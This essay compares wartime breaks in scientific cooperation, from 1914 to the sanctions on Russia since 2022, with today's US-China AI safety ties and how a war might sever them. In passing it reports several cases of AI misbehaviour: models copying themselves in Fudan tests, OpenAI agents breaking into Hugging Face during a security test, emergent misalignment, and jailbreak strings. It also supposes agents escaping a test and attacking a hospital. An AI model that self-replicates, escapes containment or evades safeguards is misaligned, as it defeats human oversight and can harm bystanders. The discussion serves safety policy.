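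The distinction between a person and his institute is an improvement on 1919, when the rules covered every German. But it helps less for a physicist in Novosibirsk, who can keep working with CERN only by finding a job abroad. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) quotes a Russian scientist who also objects to how CERN's experiments list authors from Russian institutes. The experiments' papers describe these authors' employers only as institutes covered by an agreement with CERN, and some Russians refuse to sign on those terms.

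Botanists have had the same argument over shared data. LB.ua's *Відправити в бан. Як змусити російську науку платити за війну* (2026) ("Put them under a ban: how to make Russian science pay for the war") describes the case of Anna Kuzemko, a Ukrainian who studies meadows. Her European project had more than 300,000 descriptions of plant communities, about 6,000 of them from Russia. She asked four Russian colleagues to appear as authors without naming their institutes. Only one agreed, and Kuzemko removed the Russian data. In another dispute, a Russian complained of discrimination to the ethics committee of the international association for vegetation science. The committee replied that discrimination was unacceptable but that each case had to be considered separately. The paper eventually appeared without its Ukrainian author.

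In 2026 Kuzemko and her colleagues proposed changing the association's code. Under their proposal, scientists from a country that the United Nations General Assembly had named as an aggressor would publish as independent researchers, and this would not count as discrimination. The group argued that Ukrainians suffer discrimination too, because Ukraine forbids them to publish with authors from Russian institutions. Both complaints are reasonable, but no wording of the rule can satisfy both.

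### Congresses, councils and a second counter-boycott

The International Mathematical Union's *ISC Membership* records that the union has repeatedly endorsed the rule against discrimination. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the union moved its 2022 congress from St Petersburg to the internet. It held the prize ceremony in Helsinki, where Maryna Viazovska, a Ukrainian, received one of the Fields Medals. Mathematicians in Russia could still take part from home, whereas the Strasbourg and Toronto congresses had excluded Germans. The internet made it much easier than it would have been in 1920 to punish the host country without excluding its mathematicians.

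The International Science Council, formed in 2018 by a merger of ICSU with its counterpart for social science, also opposed a boycott. Four days after the invasion, it said that "the isolation and exclusion of important scientific communities is detrimental to all" (International Science Council, 2022). The council's *International scientific collaboration* (2025) repeated the general appeal without naming Russia. Members brought proposals on the ethics of science in war and on visa refusals to the council's assembly in January 2025, but the assembly did not adopt them. According to the minutes in the council's *2025 General Assembly* (2025), a committee found them out of order because neither related to an agenda item, and suggested that the governing board study them.

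Other bodies did exclude Russian institutions. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies. The fisheries council in Copenhagen, now known as ICES, kept both Germany and Britain as members throughout the First World War, but it suspended all Russian participation in March 2022. Russia left on 9 December 2025 (ICES, 2025). Denmark, ICES's host country, was neutral in 1914 and now belongs to NATO.

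Russia has also begun to hold its own scientists back. El Español's *Rusia cambia de aliados* (March 2026) reported that the science ministry had told institutes to vet invitations to 49 "unfriendly" countries for signs of politicisation. The ministry's letter, as the article describes it, requested checks rather than the ban mentioned in the headline. Two leading Moscow universities had already been steering researchers towards Turkey and Saudi Arabia.

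In an open letter reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Україна закликає міжнародну наукову спільноту припинити співпрацю з науковими установами РФ* ("Ukraine calls on the international scientific community to stop cooperating with Russian institutions"), two Ukrainian ministries urge journals to reject without review any papers from authors at Russian institutions. They say the criterion is affiliation, not nationality.

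### What the publication counts show

Russian scientists have kept far more of their western co-authors than these decisions might suggest. In 2024 China was their most frequent partner, with 4,160 of 19,299 joint papers, followed by the United States with 3,111 and Germany with 2,489. Vedomosti's *Китай стал лидером по числу совместных научных публикаций с Россией* ("China became the leader in joint scientific publications with Russia", 2026) takes these figures from a Moscow university's yearbook.

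*Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) likewise finds that nine European Union countries collaborated with Russia at about the same rate in 2024 as in 2021. The main fall was in physics and astronomy papers with authors from several countries, where the rate went from 16.9% to 14.8%. The rate rose slightly in medicine. The estimates vary widely between countries.

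Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, finds a clearer shift among scientists who stayed in Russia. Western and northern Europe's share of their collaborations fell from 40.7% in 2013 to 35.0% in 2021, and then to 30.0% in 2023. The share fell nearly as much in those last two years as in the previous eight, but it was already falling before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Total output is harder to interpret. Times Higher Education's *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?* reports that the number of Russian papers with foreign co-authors roughly halved between 2022 and 2024, but their share stayed at about 40% because Russia published less overall in the journals counted. Sanctions explain only part of the decline. LSE (2024) reports that it started in 2019, and that in 2022 the Russian government stopped requiring scientists to publish in journals listed by the main western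 databases.

The counts may also overstate current collaboration. Science|Business' *China becomes Russia's biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties* (2024) warns that many papers published in 2023 came from work begun before the invasion. It adds that Russians have largely vanished from international conferences, where new partnerships start.

Scientific ties broke most sharply between Russia and Ukraine. Ukrainian scientists' joint papers with authors in Russia and Belarus fell more than tenfold, according to a Ukrainian state library cited in The Odessa Journal's *More than 10 Russian institutions and universities removed from international scientific organizations* (2025). Ukrainian funders had backed the refusal to publish together. Western laboratories mostly ended institutional agreements, which left individual scientists free to write papers together.

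### Which features recur

| Case | What stopped | Who decided | Who was outside | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War and boycott | Mail, congresses, joint bodies | Governments, then Allied academies | Institutions and individuals from the Central Powers | 1914 to 1926; longer for the German academies |
| Fission research | Open publication | Physicists, later governments | Everyone beyond a few laboratories | From 1940 to the end of the war, and partly beyond |
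| Germany after 1945 | Military research, seats in joint bodies | Occupying powers | Mainly institutions | About eight years |
| Cold War | Travel, some data | Governments | Individuals without a visa or permission | On and off for four decades |
| Russia since 2022 | Agreements, memberships, many meetings | Laboratories, academies, governments | Institutions and the people they employ | Since March 2022 |

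Of the later wars, the war in Ukraine most resembles the First World War. In both, academics publicly supported their own country's army, which gave foreigners grounds for treating whole institutions as part of the war effort. The excluded country later put up barriers of its own. Agreements with an end date were also vulnerable in both wars. The geodesists' convention lapsed in 1916, and CERN used the expiry of its agreement with Russia to end their cooperation. But the CERN agreement would have renewed automatically, so CERN's council had to choose to end it.

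In nearly every case, from de Sitter's letters to the joint papers of 2024, individual scientists stayed in contact longer than their institutions did. Fission research was the exception, because the physicists themselves thought contact was dangerous.

None of the three later conflicts led to another ban on people by nationality, probably partly because of the rule that ICSU adopted. It is too early to compare the length of the Russian exclusion with that of the boycott, because the IRC imposed the boycott after the fighting had stopped and the war in Ukraine is still going on.

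## What connects AI safety researchers in rival countries today?

American and Chinese AI safety researchers read each other's papers, meet at conferences and contribute to some of the same international reports. Since September 2026 their governments have also held formal talks on AI. Few of these contacts have a shared budget, and none has a treaty like the one that kept Germany and France in the same committee on the standard metre throughout the First World War.

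### Who does the work

Some AI safety researchers test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Others study a model's internal calculations to learn why it behaves as it does, or design safeguards that would still work if the model tried to get around them.

Companies have the newest models and most of the computing power. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Universities such as Berkeley, Tsinghua and Fudan do much of the published work. Governments also run AI safety institutes, which test advanced systems and study their risks. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and America's is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's counterpart, launched in February 2025, is a coalition of existing universities and institutes that seems to exist mainly to represent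 China abroad.

AI safety research is a small field. Stephen McAleese, who tracks its growth, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked in it full-time, though his count probably misses many in China. A few dozen people may therefore account for most of the personal contact between the two countries.

### Why some of it has to cross borders

Models built in rival countries often share weaknesses. In 2023 American researchers used freely available models to find strings of odd characters that made a chatbot answer requests it should have refused. The same strings worked, less reliably, on the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the researchers could not inspect. If a Chinese laboratory discovers such a flaw, an American company may therefore need to know about it.

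The need for comparable measurements is another reason. Two laboratories can give the same model the same dangerous task and get different results if one lets the model try more often or gives it better tools. Physicists agreed on units before 1914 for much the same reason. If the two governments ever agreed to limit what AI systems may do, each would also need tests that it trusted the other to run properly.

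Sharing has risks too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four: joint work might speed up AI development in general, give the rival a useful capability, expose secrets, or create an opening for sabotage. The paper concludes that common testing procedures and methods for verifying agreements are probably the safest subjects. Detailed tests for biological weapons are harder to share, because the test questions themselves can be dangerous.

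### Official scientific bodies

Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a regular scientific report on advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition and had full discretion over its content. The British government commissioned it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

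Governments take part through an advisory panel to which each country nominates one member. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the panel gave only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy. The UK government also published rules under which the authors should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. These arrangements make it easier for a government to stay involved without accepting every finding.

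China nominated a member of the panel for the second *International AI Safety Report*. The United States had backed the first edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second, though American researchers still contributed. Without US backing, the panel fell from 30 nations, as listed on the UK government's page in July 2025, to 29 in the published report.

The AI safety institutes have had their own association since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the association dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

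The British institute AISI (2026) reports that the network's members met again in 2026 alongside a machine-learning conference in Seoul. They have agreed on a list of good practices and open questions for automated tests, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Chinese testers had no say in writing the list, though they can read it once it is public.

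Like the International Association of Academies, the network lacks money. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposed joint funding partly so that the members could set up a secretariat.

The United Nations has a separate scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, with the United States voting against. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) published its preliminary report in July. The panel has two members from the United States, two from China, and one each from Russia and Singapore.

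No official scientific body therefore has the full support of both governments. China is not part of the network, to which the United States belongs, and the United States does not join China in supporting the report and the UN panel. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a similar split in diplomacy. Within about six weeks that summer, the G7 hosted AI executives in France, all 193 UN members met in Geneva, and China prepared its own World AI Conference. Scientists from both countries can still work together on the report and the UN panel, as Americans and Soviets did at Pugwash, because they take part as experts, not as government representatives.

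### Meetings of individual scientists

The closest parallel to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A small non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organises these meetings with partner institutions and funds them through private donations. The conveners were leading figures from both sides, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The first four took place near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

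In Beijing the participants agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval
- seeking power
- helping people make weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyberattacks
- deceiving its developers about its abilities or behaviour

This list isn't binding, but it has influenced research. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could copy themselves. Alibaba's Qwen model succeeded in nine out of ten trials, and Meta's Llama, an American model, succeeded in five. The test was easier than a real escape, because the researchers had given the models tools for running commands and access to their own files. Still, a Chinese laboratory had tested an American model against a limit that scientists from both countries had proposed.

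Singapore's government hosted a larger meeting in April 2025, when many researchers were already in the city for a conference. More than 100 participants, from companies, universities and governments in eleven countries, discussed which problems to work on first. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the field into assessing risks, building systems that can be trusted, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies subjects where even competitors have an interest in sharing results. Because it is a list of research problems, people who disagree about regulation could still agree on it.

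Singapore was a good choice of host because it has working relations with both powers and a serious AI research community. Pieter Eijkman made a similar case for The Hague before 1914. But Singapore, unlike China, belongs to the institutes' network.

### Papers, conferences and open models

Most knowledge still passes between the two countries without researchers having to meet. They post preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) on free servers, where anyone can read them the same day, whereas a chemist at Harvard in 1914 waited nearly a month for a German journal.

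Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that American and Chinese authors wrote about four times as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2010. Britain and China, the pair with the second most joint papers, had fewer than half as many. But the American-Chinese total grew by only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021, the slowest rise in the series.

More recent figures come from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. *Wired* magazine found that 141 of its 5,290 papers in 2025 had authors at institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. That is about 3% in both years. The magazine used an AI tool to sort the papers, so the numbers may be slightly wrong.

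Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for AI safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up only about 2% of AI research, and that Chinese institutions were less prominent in safety research than in AI research as a whole, so the number of joint safety papers must be small.

Co-authorship also leaves out ties created by migration, which was rare among scientists before 1914. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Many of those who studied in China presumably still know former classmates and teachers there.

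Companies also connect researchers when they release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Chinese companies have released many of the best open models. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The effect was strongest in a closed OpenAI model, but it also appeared in a version of Qwen, a Chinese open model. Other western researchers then used Qwen models to trace the change inside the network, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

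Open weights are more durable than most other connections. A company can stop releasing new models, but it cannot take back copies people have already downloaded. But these copies soon fall behind the newest systems.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, the Chinese and American governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series followed. More senior officials lead the new talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the September round, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

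Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate statements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The statements otherwise agree closely, but neither defines what counts as an incident.

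Three days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that it was willing to keep talking to the Americans, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would give AI safety researchers a direct part in the talks, because finance officials don't know how to test a model. The incident channel could work without the researchers, at least for a first warning, but someone would then have to judge whether the warning was technically credible.

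Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the summit that he opposed "globalist regulation" of it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* ("Xi Jinping's request to the US") reports that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that Trump sounded more willing in a television interview that week, when he said both leaders wanted reasonable safety rules.

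Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this. That makes his account, which comes from only one side, weak evidence of an agreement.

The governments had set the next round for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That is close to the testing exchange Bessent described, and would need much more technical work than a telephone line.

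### Who could end each tie

| Tie | Host | Who pays | Legal basis | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain | British government | Request from the 2023 summit | Britain; any country can withdraw its support |
| Network of AI safety institutes (without China) | Members in turn, with Britain as coordinator | Mainly each member for itself | Voluntary agreement | Its members |
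| UN scientific panel | United Nations | UN funds and voluntary contributions | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum and local partners | Private donors | None | Organisers; either government, by stopping travel |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore | Singapore's government | None | Singapore could stop further meetings, but the text is public |
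| Major conferences | Non-profit bodies, many of them American | Fees and sponsors | Ordinary company law, subject to sanctions | Organisers; governments, through visas and sanctions |
| Preprints and open models | Online servers and companies | Servers' funders; companies | Licences | Servers and companies, for new material only |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | The two governments | Parallel statements after a summit | Either government |

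The UN panel has the firmest legal basis, because no single country can abolish it, but it summarises research and does not test models. The US–China dialogue has the most powerful members but one of the weakest foundations. It also grew out of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it even if neither side had any complaint about AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the current trade truce has a deadline in January.

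The United States and China also have an older agreement on science, which they first signed in 1979 and renewed for five years in December 2024. But American officials said that the new version covered only basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, a category in which they include AI.

### Strain in peacetime

The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It allows some sales under licence, but Chinese researchers still have less computing power than they would otherwise. This affects safety research too, because large experiments need the same chips as large products.

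American companies also limit who may use their models. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic, which had never offered its models there, extended its ban in September 2025 to companies elsewhere with majority Chinese ownership. A researcher at Tsinghua therefore cannot openly test the newest American systems, as a colleague at Berkeley can, and has to rely on open models or published results.

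Accusations of theft make exceptions harder to arrange. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). One way to copy a model is to send it huge numbers of questions and train another model on its answers. Safety testers also send large numbers of unusual questions, so a company might struggle to distinguish them from people trying to copy its model.

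Companies publish less as well. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of how it had built the model, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers to protect its lead. The companies mainly want to keep secrets from competitors at home, but researchers abroad lose access too.

Travel between the United States and China has become difficult. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May the American government said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", although Trump later said that Chinese students were welcome. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City that year, partly because so many researchers had trouble getting American visas.

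Sanctions have affected conferences and journals. In 2019 the IEEE, a large American engineering society, barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers, then reversed the decision within days. In March 2026 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference published rules that would have kept out papers from a wide range of institutions under American sanctions. The China Association for Science and Technology withdrew travel money for the conference in response. The organisers soon apologised, said the rules went further than the law required, and narrowed them.

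The NeurIPS dispute was a small boycott and counter-boycott, although lawyers' caution caused it and no one had called for Chinese scientists to be punished. It ended quickly because the organisers could correct the rule themselves, whereas in 1925 the International Research Council needed two-thirds of all its members' votes to correct its own.

Neutral hosts are also under pressure. On 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the American government announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad, and American-based companies are exempt. The rule doesn't prevent Singapore from hosting a meeting, but its government might now need American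 permission to import computers for both sides to test models together.

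## What would a great-power war do to those connections?

In a war between the United States and China, AI safety researchers could probably still read what the other side had already published, but they probably couldn't learn much about its newest systems. In 1914 scientists kept publishing, but blockades and censors stopped their journals from arriving. In AI the greater danger is that companies and governments would stop researchers from publishing at all.

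Writers on AI have looked to precedents other than the scientists' boycott. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed an "entente" of democracies to stay ahead in AI. The magazine Current Affairs argues against him by citing the First World War as an example of how alliances turn a small incident into a world war. Common Dreams, an American news site, compares AI with the atomic bomb project. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the International Dialogues on AI Safety to the Pugwash conferences. Published attempts to apply the boycott to AI are hard to find. Any forecast drawn from it is therefore an inference, and it is uncertain because no great powers have fought each other directly since AI safety became a field.

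### Declarations of loyalty

In March 2026, in peacetime, scientific bodies took sides within days over the NeurIPS conference's sanctions rule. The organisers published the rule on 23 March. Two days later, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or do academic work for it (Caixin Global, 2026). By 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology had accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). The association also said it would not count papers from the conference as representative achievements in its own projects, according to AcademicJobs' *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash*. A jobs website is a weak source for that detail, but several newspapers confirm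 the boycott.

These statements were much milder than the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three. The Chinese bodies were objecting to a real rule that affected their members, whereas the manifesto's signatories denied killings they had not investigated. But a national association speaks for people it has not consulted, and in a war it might make claims about who started the fighting or bombed a city.

The organisers of 1914 needed weeks of telegrams to collect their names. Today, organisers could send everyone the full text in a minute, and critics could post contrary evidence the same afternoon. This would help careful people, but it would also let organisers collect a thousand names before anyone had checked a claim, so the speed probably does more harm than good. The field's small size makes this worse. If about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, 93 signatories would be about one in twelve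 of them.

Another difference is migration, which was rare before 1914. In peacetime, the many researchers who studied in China and now work in America are one of the strongest links between the two countries. In a war, they would face the kind of suspicion Arthur Schuster faced in Britain, and colleagues might expect them to prove their loyalty by cutting contact with the people they know best.

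### War work

Fritz Haber had to turn his institute over to gas research, but some AI safety researchers would hardly need to change projects for war work. Someone who tests whether a model can break into a computer network also learns how to make it do so. Bucknall and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on cooperation between rivals that some safety techniques also make models more capable. Their example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which companies use to make chatbots both safer and more useful.

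Many of these researchers would also be working for military suppliers before a war began. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In 1914 most scientists worked at universities, and governments had to recruit them or wait for them to volunteer.

A company can also move its staff quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff moved over from other work. This shift is good for safety, but managers who can move people into safety research within months could move them out just as fast if the government had more urgent orders.

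A war could bring more money for research on keeping AI systems under control, because no army wants a weapon that ignores its orders. But most of the results would be secret, so each side would have to find the same flaws separately. Secrecy could also keep people from voicing doubts at home. Common Dreams argues that it suppressed atomic scientists' objections to the military use of their work. A researcher who thought his own side's system was dangerous could lawfully tell few people, and telling a colleague in the enemy country might be treason.

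### Cut channels

The ease of copying papers is the one difference from 1914 that clearly helps. Willem de Sitter needed many months and three papers to explain Einstein's theory to British readers. A researcher in a neutral country could now download a Chinese paper, translate it by machine and post it for Americans within an hour. Governments could block websites, but they would struggle to find and stop every copy.

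This helps only with published work. In the autumn of 2026, four researchers from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up AI development. They concluded that the company was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its reason, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), was that the data could help competitors speed up their own research.

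The METR report described a danger, but its evidence was also evidence about how to build better models. Anthropic was protecting a lead over other companies in peacetime. A government protecting a lead over an enemy would have a much stronger reason to remove the same pages, and might not allow the report at all.

Companies sometimes publish results even when doing so could help their competitors. OpenAI released figures on how well its models predict text, a rough measure of how much they have learned in the first stage of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the concern. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes his explanation and welcomes the release. But Pachocki was considering what business rivals would learn, and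 a wartime censor would decide differently.

Open models might disappear too. The newsletter axrlab mentions forecasts in which the United States and China both ban companies from releasing model weights. These forecasts are speculative, but such a ban would remove the main way for outsiders to study the inner workings of a rival country's systems.

### How quickly would news go out of date?

In 1917 a German chemistry journal took about 500 days to reach Harvard. We could judge what such a delay would mean in AI by how much the systems would change in that time.

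METR measures AI progress by time horizon. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts need for each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it should complete half the time. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows during a delay by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time).

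The doubling time depends on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019. Using an updated set of tasks, METR (2026) found 196.5 days over the whole period but 130.8 days since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, gives four months.

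If the horizon doubles every four months (about 122 days), a 500-day delay spans 4.1 doublings, and the horizon grows about 17-fold. If it doubles every seven months (about 213 days), the delay spans 2.3 doublings, and the horizon grows about fivefold.

| Delay of the German journal at Harvard | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 131 days | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days (before the war) | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
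| 150 days (1919) | 2.3 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 500 days (1917) | 17 times | 14 times | 5 times |

Suppose the last report to get through described systems that could do one-hour tasks. By the time a researcher read it, the newest systems would be able to do tasks that take somewhere between five and 17 hours.

These figures measure how outdated the information would be, not how much safety would be lost. Late news of a flaw in an old model is nearly as useful as fresh news if the flaw still exists in a new one, but even a short delay is too long if a safeguard stops working after a single doubling.

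The 17-fold figure may also be too high for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI systems there complete much shorter tasks than the chart implies, and that the gap is widening. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November 2026 that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

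War could also change the rate of progress. A war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, might slow progress on both sides, while military spending might speed it up. Few findings would arrive exactly 500 days late, since a public paper could arrive the same day and a secret one might never arrive.

### Control by one side

The 2026 NeurIPS conference is due to take place in Sydney, but an American non-profit runs it. The organisers first said they were "required by law to comply with US sanctions", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). A meeting held outside the United States is therefore still subject to American law if its organiser is American.

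The Transmitter (2026) reports that the organisers blamed the rule's excessive reach on poor communication with their lawyers. The Treasury database the organisers had linked to included Chinese AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China (2026). Existing law is already fairly strict about the institutions it covers. Caixin Global notes that in 2004 the Treasury allowed Americans to do ordinary peer review and copyediting for sanctioned parties, but warned that substantially rewriting their work, or writing with them, could be a prohibited service.

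In 2026 the organisers could correct their mistake because they had gone further than the law required. If the American government added every leading Chinese university to the list during a war, the law would require their exclusion and organisers could not reverse it. The founders of the International Research Council (IRC) needed three conferences to set up their exclusion, whereas a government today would only have to add names to a list.

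Neither side could monopolise the field as the IRC tried to, because a new AI conference or preprint server costs very little. AcademicJobs reports that the China Association for Science and Technology redirected its NeurIPS money to other conferences within days. The ease of setting up alternatives protects Chinese researchers from isolation, but it also makes a lasting split easier, because each side could rely on its own conferences and would feel less pressure to regain access to the other's.

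### Exclusion after the fighting

The exclusion of German scientists lasted from 1919 to 1926, and in its last year it remained in place only because too few countries voted. Sanctions lists could persist in a similar way, since a name usually stays on until an official removes it, and few officials would want to be the first to remove one after a war.

AI changes much more in seven years than chemistry did. METR's measurements begin in 2019, so a researcher excluded for the past seven years would have missed every model in the series. Archived papers would help him catch up, but he would have had no say in the tests and standards others agreed on in the meantime. Many AI safety researchers now expect extreme risks within a few years, though Mother Jones notes that others strongly dispute their premises. If the risks do arrive that soon, a post-war exclusion as long as the IRC's could cover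 the whole period in which cooperation mattered most.

After a war, companies would be harder to reopen to foreign researchers than academies were. The IRC could readmit Germany by a vote, but no scientific body has the power to give a Chinese university access to Anthropic's models. APS News (2026), the magazine of the American Physical Society, argues that obstacles to scientific exchange are already greater than during the Cold War, partly because of science's own success. AI is a good example, because its commercial value gives companies a reason for secrecy that Picard's academy never had.

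### Would the research split at once?

The case for an immediate split has four premises:

1. Both sides in a great-power war would use AI as a weapon.
2. Companies in the warring countries build the most advanced systems, and their governments could order them to keep secrets.
3. Research on the safety of these systems reveals what they can do or how to defeat them.
4. Governments at war try to keep both kinds of information from the enemy.

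If all four premises are true, exchange between the two sides would stop almost as soon as the war began. The third is the weakest. It holds for the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report and for tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, but it fails for much other work. Sharing a rule that laboratories should give every model the same number of attempts at a task, for example, reveals nothing about any particular model. Bucknall and colleagues favour cooperation on testing procedures largely for this reason. The argument therefore supports a rapid end to exchange about the newest systems, but not about everything the field studies.

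People who expect some contact to continue can reply with an argument from self-interest:

1. Some failures of AI systems would hurt both sides, whoever built the system.
2. A side that discovered such a danger would be safer if the other side knew about it too.
3. It could send a warning without giving away anything valuable.
4. The other side would believe the warning.

An incident in July 2026 supports the first premise. During a security test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. The second premise is reasonable when neither side can contain the danger alone. Whether the third holds depends on what the warning reveals. Telling an enemy that terrorists have found a dangerous use for an old, freely available model does the sender little harm, but describing a flaw in a new military system could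 do the sender great harm.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because "your system is unsafe, switch it off" is also what an enemy would say about a system that worked well. In 1914 Johannes Stark rejected evidence about Belgium even from colleagues in the neutral Netherlands. Suppose that American AI agents escaped from a test during a war and shut down a Chinese hospital. If American officials said that nobody had ordered the attack, they would be telling the truth, but Chinese officials would have almost no reason to believe them.

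Some warnings can be checked without trusting the sender. If a researcher sends a string of characters that makes chatbots ignore their safeguards, the recipient can try it on their own model in minutes. No such test exists for a warning that a model is hiding its intentions. Noema's comparison with Pugwash is only partly encouraging, because Soviet and American scientists met while their countries were at peace with each other. A war would most likely split research on advanced systems quickly, though a few warnings that the other side could check for itself might still get through.

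### What researchers could do

Researchers would have to make most of the useful preparations before a war. The International Association of Academies sought a Dutch caretaker after the fighting had started, when it was too late.

Copied archives would be the cheapest option. The organisers of the International Geophysical Year kept its measurements in both rival countries, so neither could keep the other from the records. AI researchers could store papers, public tests and open models on servers in several countries. But nobody can recall a copy, so if a test turned out to contain useful instructions for an attack, the enemy would have it for good. The archive should therefore hold only material that is already public. Its contents would also go out of date quickly, at roughly the rates in the table above.

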